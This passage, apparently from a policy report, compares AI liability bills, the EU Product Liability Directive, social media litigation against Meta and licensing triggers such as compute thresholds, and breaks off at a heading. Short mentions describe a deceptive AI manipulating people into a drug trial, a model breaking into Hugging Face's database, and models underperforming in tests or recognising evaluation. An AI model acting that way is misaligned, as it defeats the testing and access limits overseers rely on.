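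The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, avoids the problem of a list by defining both AI systems and harm very broadly. An AI system includes any software that can use algorithms to make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. Harm includes physical injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, and emotional distress. The bill also defines a product's "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would make it harder for a developer to argue that it never designed the behavior that caused an injury.

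A claimant who alleges a careless design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This could be difficult when only the developer knows how it trained the model. The bill removes this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and the court may infer a defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The bill also imposes strict liability for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", but it doesn't make clear whether a claimant using that route would still have to prove a reasonable alternative.

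The bill would give developers several defenses. They would not have to warn about a risk that was open and obvious to an ordinary user, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. They would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by another company's unauthorized changes. Following safety regulations would count in their favor but would not fully protect them.

Under the bill, which Congress has not enacted, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, which would give businesses a reason to check whom they buy from. Developers could not use contracts to escape these duties. Victims would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its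 cause, and for children the period would start at 18. States could pass stronger protections.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. If a company refuses to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows is likely.

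A company can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal when an AI model does something new. If it succeeds, the victim bears the loss, as under negligence. The company is still responsible for defects that its own software updates introduce.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant couldn't use it against a biased hiring tool. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive was never adopted (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded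 Law*), so those claims still depend on national laws.

| Text | Systems covered | What the claimant must prove | Main protection for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Humane Technology framework | The most capable models and a list of uses | An unreasonably unsafe design or inadequate warnings, which caused the harm | Presumption of reasonable care for companies that test and disclose |
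| AI LEAD Act | Almost any AI system | Careless design or warnings, a broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect, which caused the harm | Alternative-design test; no duty to warn adults of obvious risks |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products, including commercial software | A defect that caused the damage, with presumptions in hard cases | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

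### The cost of suing

Lawsuits would still be expensive under better statutes. R Street Institute's *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that courts are too slow and expensive to govern a technology that changes this quickly. The institute, which favors free markets, says 70 to 80 percent of American tort costs go to lawyers and administration. It expects companies to spend years disputing which of them caused an injury, and it expects the technology to have changed by the time a court sets a precedent.

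High legal costs are a much bigger problem for compensation than for deterrence. If a company spends $40 million on a case and the victims receive $10 million of it, the company still has a $40 million incentive to avoid another case. But legal costs also fall on companies that did nothing wrong, and they keep people with small claims out of court.

R Street also objects that the AI LEAD Act's open-ended standards would push developers towards the most cautious reading of the law, which is easier for large companies to follow than for startups. Lyons (2025) raises the same worry about competition in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*. R Street would rely more on industry standards, transparency scaled to the risk, and quicker ways to settle common disputes. The standards and transparency could make liability work better, because a court has less to work out when it can compare a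 company's conduct with a published standard. R Street accepts that some liability is necessary when defective systems cause tangible injuries.

### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant who relies on negligence has to prove two causal links. If a family sues over a death, they must show that both the chatbot and the company's carelessness contributed to it. If the company skipped a safety test, for example, the family needs evidence that the test would have revealed the danger and led the company to change the chatbot or delay its release. Weil argues that the link between carelessness and harm is hard to prove with AI because nobody can trace it through the inside of the model, and that strict liability would remove the need to prove it.

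Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax the rules when proof would otherwise be impossible. If a company failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. By this reasoning, a family that proved a company had skipped testing whether its AI encouraged suicide could get its case to a jury without showing what the tests would have found.

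Courts also don't need to understand a model to judge its behavior. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

Some disputes about causation would remain under any liability rule. OpenAI's claim about Adam Raine's mental health concerns whether ChatGPT caused his death, and his parents would have to answer it even if OpenAI were strictly liable. A jury may find it easier to resolve such doubts against a company it thinks was careless. Ramakrishnan therefore suspects that judgments about negligence would still influence cases under strict liability, but less openly.

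Other harms have no suitable claimant. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI-driven election interference or misinformation, because the damage spreads across the public. Nobody could sue a developer, either, if its published research helped a rival catch up and this led a third company to rush out an unsafe model. Borders add another obstacle. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. A patient who gets bad advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would owe anything.

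### Harms too large to pay for

Some AI accidents could do more damage than any developer could pay for. In those cases, the choice between negligence and strict liability directly affects safety. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programs, and the table uses Ramakrishnan's figures for their cost and effect. The last column adds each program's cost to the developer's expected loss, which can never exceed its $5 billion.

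| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program because it costs less overall. The advanced program would cost another $40 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million. Under negligence, the developer could escape liability by showing reasonable care. If it expected a jury to accept the advanced program as reasonable care, it would spend $50 million on that program rather than face an expected cost of $60 million with the basic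 one.

On these numbers, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, although Ramakrishnan concludes that it gives a significant incentive to adopt both that program and the advanced one. If a jury would find anything less than the comprehensive program negligent, the developer could spend $200 million to comply, choose the basic program at an expected cost of $60 million, or do nothing at a cost of $100 million. No rule that only takes the developer's assets after the catastrophe can make the comprehensive program worth buying for the developer, even though that program would be by far the best choice for everyone else.

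Compulsory insurance might close some of this gap. If the law made the company with $10 million insure against the full $40 million of harm it might cause, an insurer that judged the risk accurately would charge about $4 million without the precaution and $0.8 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit. The company would take the precaution because doing so would save it $3.2 million in premiums. If the insurer charged every company the same, the precaution would not lower the company's premium.

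*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers make their customers safer. Insurance by itself weakens the incentive to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by auditing customers, basing each customer's premium on its risk, refusing to cover careless customers and paying for safety research. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the benefit is likely to be greatest for catastrophes that hurt third parties, because companies' own customers put little pressure on them to prevent those.

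Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. An insurer owned by a single developer would not qualify. The members of a mutual would have good reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But they would still have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and premiums can reward a precaution only to the extent that the insurer can measure how much it reduces the risk. Trout doesn't expect such an arrangement to form unless governments require it.

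Weil's answer is to award punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system running a drug trial manipulated people into joining and some suffered terrible side effects, a court could award them compensation, then add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that a similarly deceptive but more patient system might have caused. This works only if near misses are common. By Weil's arithmetic, if the most anyone could insure were $5 billion and there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a $5 trillion catastrophe. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could account for just $50 billion. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to require official approval before release as a backstop.

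### The incentive not to look

Liability can discourage developers from researching how dangerous their systems are. A company that tests its model and finds a problem creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to prove causation, and to seek punitive damages because the company knew of the problem. It can avoid creating that evidence by not testing. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have long faced the same incentive not to test, but regulators often require them to test and report. AI developers face fewer such requirements, and they hold much of the expertise needed to understand the risks.

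Liability can favor the more dangerous way of releasing a model. If criminals misuse a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer may have logs of the misuse. If they download an open model and run it themselves, their victims may never be able to prove which model they used. The developer is then less likely to pay, even though it has given up much of its control over misuse. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because victims still have to prove that the developer's model was involved. Under a negligence rule, a court can at least penalize a developer for choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason.

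Legislatures could reduce the temptation by raising damages for companies that failed to investigate or disclose injuries, or didn't hire independent experts to look for the relevant risks. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks these measures are worth considering but doubts they would be enough.

In a 2024 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought they were emerging. The newer article still favors negligence over strict liability, but argues that the law should also require leading developers to investigate and reduce their risks before harm occurs, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

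## What social media shows about liability

For most of their history, American social media companies had little reason to fear lawsuits over harm to their users. Then, in 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and most US states settled with it for at least $12.1 billion. This change allows a rough before-and-after test of liability. But the platforms had the same features in countries without America's legal protection, so weak liability in the United States can't fully explain the harm.

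### How Section 230 kept cases out of court

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory post because it screened what users wrote, as a publisher would. Four years earlier its rival CompuServe had escaped liability because it did no screening. Together the rulings gave online services a reason not to screen users' posts. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides.

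Courts read the provision broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to remove the posts. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after AOL knew about the posts. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

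A company that invokes Section 230 must show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the harmful material came from someone else. Judges often decide these questions before the plaintiff can demand internal documents. The law therefore stopped most plaintiffs from collecting damages and from finding out what companies knew.

Early attempts to sue over a platform's design mostly failed. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), Herrick's former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the dating app to send hundreds of strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was a defective product because it had no good way to stop impersonators. A federal appeals court ruled for Grindr because the design claim depended on what the former boyfriend had posted.

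### How *Lemmon v. Snap* opened a way through

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Parents of two of the men sued Snapchat's maker, Snap. They alleged that Snap kept the filter even though it knew many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour.

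The federal appeals court for the western states let the case proceed in May 2021. It held that the parents were suing Snap over its duty, as the maker of a product, to design that product with reasonable care. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without monitoring or changing anything its users posted. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash. Snap removed the filter the next month.

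*Lemmon* suggests asking what a company would have had to do differently. Section 230 probably blocks the claim if the company would have had to remove or edit users' posts, but the claim may survive if the company could have changed its own tool. This test is easy to apply to a filter that alters faces, because the company supplies the filter. It is harder to apply to an endless feed, because the company designs the scrolling but other users supply nearly all the content.

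Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, drew that line in November 2023. She let families sue over weak parental controls and poor age checks. But she held that Section 230 barred their design claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, because adding these would make the platforms publish less of what users post.

### The Los Angeles verdict

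The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had begun using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in state court, and TikTok and Snap settled before trial. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that, because of Section 230, jurors were told to ignore the content she had watched.

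On March 25, 2026, the jury found both remaining companies negligent and awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently dissented.

Causation was the main dispute. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said its records showed she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for about a minute a day on average. But Kaley only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not the only cause or even the main one.

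In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The defendants objected throughout the trial that questions about design were straying into content, so the appeal could test how far *Lemmon* extends.

Meta's share of the award is $4.2 million, about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The award alone is unlikely to influence Meta's decisions, but the thousands of similar lawsuits still pending could. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much as Kaley, the total would be $18 billion. Companies have since avoided a second verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for test trials settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with every company (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With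 Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Another trial ended during jury selection in November when Snap, the last defendant, settled (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

Some claims were weaker than Kaley's. One teenager dropped his suit against Meta after settling with the other companies. Meta said he had averaged only minutes a day on its apps and had created most of his accounts after hiring a lawyer, according to KQED's *Meta Faces Up to $1.4 Trillion Reckoning as Youth-Addiction Trial Opens* (2026).

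### The New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under two laws, and the court heard the claims separately. According to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a jury found on March 24 that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. In May a judge heard the claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the community as a whole.

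Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled for New Mexico in August, calling Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis, as Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reported. He also found that the platforms had facilitated child sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to set up a $567 million fund, which will pay for mental health screening, treatment and education over five years. IAPP's *A view from DC* compares this to cleaning up pollution, because the money is for repairing the damage, not a fine for past conduct.

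The judge also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month (about three hours a day), display warnings, and restrict its AI chatbots. The order applies only to children in New Mexico, sets no deadline, and faces an appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### The states' settlement

The largest case began with newspaper reports in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. A group of states investigated, and 29 of them sued in federal court in 2023. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to encourage compulsive use, misled the public about the risks, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026.

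Neither side could have known what losing would cost. The states calculated that Meta might owe $1.4 trillion, while Meta proposed $4 million. KQED reports that Gonzalez Rogers called the first figure extreme and the second underwhelming. A company deciding in 2015 how much to spend on teenage safety could hardly have estimated that liability.

The parties settled in the trial's second week, and the judge approved the consent judgment, a settlement enforceable as a court order, on August 26 (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay them at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if rivals adopt comparable protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). Meta puts the total at $18 billion, which apparently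 includes a separate award for Texas (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The guaranteed amount averages $1.21 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The main design terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

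- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one.
- Notifications are off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- Meta must stop offering minors filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and must offer them a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalized.
- Meta must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
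- Meta must detect users under 18 and remove those under 13.
- An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

The attorney general's summary also lists a "ban" on showing minors the number of likes, but the judgment only requires the apps to hide the counts by default. Scientific American also describes the counts as hidden by default, and adds that the apps will prompt minors after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

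In return, the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for a model that detects children under 13, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side gets all it wanted in a settlement.

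| Case | Legal basis | Money | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | Negligence | $6 million, $4.2 million of it from Meta | None |
| New Mexico, March and August | Consumer protection and public nuisance | $942 million | Monthly time limit, warnings, chatbot restrictions |
| States' settlement, August | Consumer protection and children's privacy | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion | Daily time limit, night block, hidden likes, age checks, auditor |

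### Paying more if rivals follow

If only one platform limits teenagers' time, they may just move to a competitor. Meta (2026) acknowledged this when it announced the settlement, saying the protections would be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube also adopted them.

The settlement deals with this problem in two ways. If Meta's rivals agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit drops from two hours to one, and its night block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta also owes the last $5 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features and together pay a matching sum.

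Suppose Meta and a single rival each earn $10 billion a year from teenagers. If Meta alone adopts limits, it loses $3 billion, and $2 billion of that goes to the rival. If both adopt limits, teenagers gain nothing by switching and each company loses $1 billion.

| | Rival has no limits | Rival adopts limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta earns | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| Rival earns | $12 billion | $9 billion |

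Once the settlement binds Meta, Meta gains $2 billion a year if the rival joins, or $20 billion over ten years, so it would pay an extra $5 billion to bring the rival in. But the rival would lose $3 billion a year by joining and would also have to pay the states, so it will refuse unless it expects to lose more in court.

The contingent payment gives the states a reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube, because success would bring in money from Meta too, but it doesn't directly change whether those rivals choose to adopt limits. It could also lead Meta to support laws that bind the whole industry, depending on how many teenagers Meta would otherwise lose. If the rivals' limits were worth less than $500 million a year to Meta, Meta would be better off if the rivals refused to adopt them.

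Even if every company agreed to a limit of one hour a day, a teenager using three companies' platforms could still scroll for three hours. Legislation could set a combined limit across all platforms, though it would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

### From broad duties to a list of features

Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair and deceptive practices in general terms, and negligence is just as open-ended. Plaintiffs could therefore challenge features that legislators had never considered, such as autoplay and cosmetic filters, even though none of the laws behind these cases mentions them. On this point, the cases support the argument for the root-cause approach.

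But the states' case ended in rules as detailed as a statute's. The settlement blocks notifications on school days from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. between August 15 and June 15. The rules apply only to Meta, whose lawyers negotiated them with prosecutors without a vote in any legislature. They may also go further than a court could have. Default time limits and night blocks are central to the settlement, and Meta could agree to them even though Gonzalez Rogers had held that families couldn't demand them through their design claims.

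Meta's obligations last for a decade, during which a list of features can grow outdated. A settlement covers only what its negotiators include, and the multistate settlement appears to leave out AI chatbots. Time limits on Instagram and Facebook should restrict chats inside those apps, but none of the announced terms addresses chatbots in separate apps or what a chatbot may say to a child. Hay, Knauth and Jones reported that New Mexico's order does include safeguards for chatbots. The judge could add them because public nuisance law isn't confined to any particular technology, which allows liability to extend to new products.

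The remedies also came late. Kaley won her verdict about 14 years after she started using YouTube. Section 230 accounts for much of the delay, but nearly five years passed between *Lemmon* and the verdict, and three between the states' lawsuit and their settlement. In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026)), about eight years after that use became a scandal. Meta has said it will appeal.

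The threat of liability may have had some effect earlier. Meta introduced Instagram accounts with special protections for teenagers in September 2024, the year after the states sued. But it was also facing pressure from Congress and the press. Child safety experts and some former employees called Meta's safety features window dressing.

AI developers will probably have to pay for harms sooner than social media companies did. Section 230 protects a service from claims over information that someone else provides, but a chatbot composes its own replies, and courts haven't settled whether the law covers them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI eight months after her son's death and reached a settlement 15 months after that.

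### A narrow exception for sex trafficking

In 2018, before *Lemmon*, Congress passed FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which removed Section 230's protection for one named harm. It let victims of sex trafficking sue a website whose own conduct violated the federal trafficking law, and it let states prosecute the website. FOSTA also created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises from 10 years to 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that the site contributes to sex trafficking.

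Prosecutors hardly used the new crime. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that by March 2021 the Justice Department had brought one case under the aggravated offence. Prosecutors had not sought restitution for victims under that provision, and no court had awarded civil damages under it. Justice Department officials told the GAO that the law was still fairly new and that older criminal statutes worked well. The department had seized Backpage, the main target of the campaign for FOSTA, a few days before President Trump signed the bill.

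Websites reacted much faster than prosecutors. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, before the law took effect, because it did not want to risk its other services. The GAO found that the market for commercial sex had scattered across many sites, some of which had moved abroad, and that this made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence. The seizure of Backpage probably also contributed to the scattering.

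Victims' right to sue was also narrow. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a site is liable only if it knowingly benefited from taking part in trafficking itself, and that failing to remove the material isn't enough. FOSTA named a harm almost everyone condemns, but lawful services withdrew and few victims recovered anything. Like the Take It Down Act, it gave companies a reason to remove too much.

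### Australia's minimum age

Australia set a simpler test for liability, under which no child has to prove an injury. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. A company that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, while children and their parents face none. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a year before it took effect.

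Within weeks, the law had changed what companies did on a scale that liability in the United States had not matched in 25 years. In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, reported that platforms had deactivated, removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, or roughly two for every Australian aged 10 to 16.

But a count of closed accounts doesn't show how many children stopped using social media. Some children had several accounts, some accounts were inactive, and a child can open a new one with a false age or an older sibling's help. Children can also watch some videos without logging in. The count also doesn't show whether anyone sleeps better or feels less anxious. The regulator has commissioned a study that will follow young people and their parents for at least two years. Because the law took effect across Australia on the same day, researchers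 have no Australian comparison group that wasn't subject to it.

Other governments acted before there were any such results. By August 2026, more than two dozen countries had enacted bans or begun considering similar restrictions, according to KQED. Jen King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told the station that companies had brought these blunt measures on themselves by resisting milder regulation.

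Australia's law covers services for which a significant purpose is to let users interact socially with each other. A chatbot that talks to one child at a time doesn't fit that description, so this law still allows a 14-year-old who loses an Instagram account to confide in an AI companion. The age limit quickly restricted the product it named but didn't cover a substitute that was already on the market.

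### What the science supports

Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that the evidence did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, although the platforms may harm some teenagers and help others. The US Surgeon General was more cautious, warning in *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) that nobody could yet conclude that the platforms were safe enough for children.

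It is hard to show that social media causes depression in teenagers, partly because most studies only compare heavy users with light ones. Heavy users tend to be more depressed, but depression may also lead teenagers to spend more time online, and a troubled home may cause both.

Studies with better designs have found modest harm, mostly in college students and adults. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times after 2004. When it arrived, students' mental health worsened by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved by a similar amount. Neither study tested children or today's endless video feeds.

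A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority. Suppose that out of 100 teenagers, 5 are worse off by 0.6 standard deviations and 95 are better off by 0.03. The average change is

(5 × −0.6 + 95 × 0.03) / 100 = −0.0015,

which even a very large study would probably report as no effect. Kaley could be one of the five. Her jury had to decide only whether negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in one person's suffering, so its verdict doesn't contradict the National Academies and doesn't refute them either. Biedscheid's finding covers a whole state, but he reached it by weighing the experts the two sides had called, and an appeal could still overturn it.

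Compensating one injured person doesn't require knowing how social media affects teenagers in general, but default time limits and age bans do, because they restrict the 95 along with the five. The settlement provides for a research foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, but its first results will arrive after Meta has had to change its apps.

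## Licensing and approval before release

The social media verdicts came years after companies had introduced the features in dispute. Licensing instead requires a company to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a product, as governments already require for medicines and airliners. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for the most powerful AI models before political opinion in Washington turned against regulation. As of December 2026, Congress is considering licensing again.

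### How a licence would work

A licensing law needs a threshold, such as a set amount of computation used to train a model. A developer that crosses it must apply for approval before a specified event, usually public release.

The developer then submits evidence, which could include tests of whether the model helps people build weapons or break into computers, and a plan for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Someone other than the developer, such as the regulator's staff or a private organization, checks the evidence and runs further tests.

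The regulator can approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as requiring the developer to offer it only through a monitored service. Under a true licence, the developer needs approval before releasing the model. If the regulator can only block models it has found to be dangerous, the developer can release the model without approval unless the regulator blocks it.

The regulator's work continues after approval because developers keep changing their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that an audit's findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A licensing law therefore has to define which changes require a new application, and should let the regulator suspend an approval.

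A drug company applies for approval of a drug for a particular condition, so the regulator knows what to test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models don't offer such a clear target. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code, and its scores on standard tests are often poor predictors of how well it will do any of these.

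### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Main advantage | Dangerous system it can miss | Harmless system it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Developers can estimate it in advance | An efficient model that "thinks" for longer | A large model with no dangerous skills |
| Measured capability | Closest to the danger itself | A model that does worse in tests than in use | A capable model with strong safeguards |
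| Company size | Can cover everything a company does | A model from a small or new company | A large company's modest model |
| Intended use | Shows regulators what to test | A general model that someone uses for another purpose | A simple tool in a listed field |

A capability trigger requires someone to run tests before anyone knows whether the law applies, and experts can disagree about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the danger from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities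 than the company believes, and may recognize when they are being tested more often than it thinks.

Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects. This works well for a hiring tool or a diagnostic system, but less well for an AI agent that does something nobody intended, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's database.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach has the advantage of covering dangers that don't come from any one product, such as a developer protecting its weights badly or using unreleased models carelessly. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 would have set different levels of duty by company size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI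 development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures were $5 billion and $10 billion.

Under those definitions, a start-up that had spent $3 billion but had no revenue would not have counted as "large", so it would not have had to publish a safety framework, however capable its models were.

The July bill also applied only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Requiring both conditions leaves out every dangerous system that either of them misses. A law that required either condition would leave out fewer dangerous systems but burden more harmless ones.

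### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can release the model without approval, so this isn't licensing, but the Commission can later order it off the market.

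Engineers usually estimate training computation with the formula

C ≈ 6ND.

N is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

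6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

a third of the EU's threshold.

A month later DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3 to reason at length before answering. R1 solved 80 percent of the problems from a 2024 American high school mathematics competition, up from 39 percent for V3 and about the same as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek later said the extra training cost $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3, so the total computation was still far below 10^25 operations.

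R1 uses much of its extra computation when it answers questions. Generating one token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters active for each token (about 37 billion for R1). A 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations, and an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 20 times as many. The EU's threshold doesn't count the computation used to answer questions, and including it would hardly help, because a million of the longer answers would add less than a thousandth to V3's training total. California's vetoed SB 1047 had the same problem with o1-mini.

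The EU could lower its computation threshold, but the rules would then cover more harmless models, and training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, developers could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only 1.25 × 10^24 operations three years later.

The AI Act handles this better by letting the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users, and letting the developer of a model above it argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The threshold is therefore a starting point for a decision about capability. The Commission still needs people who can make that decision, and someone has to notice a model below the threshold before the Commission can designate it.

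### Disclosure laws in California and New York

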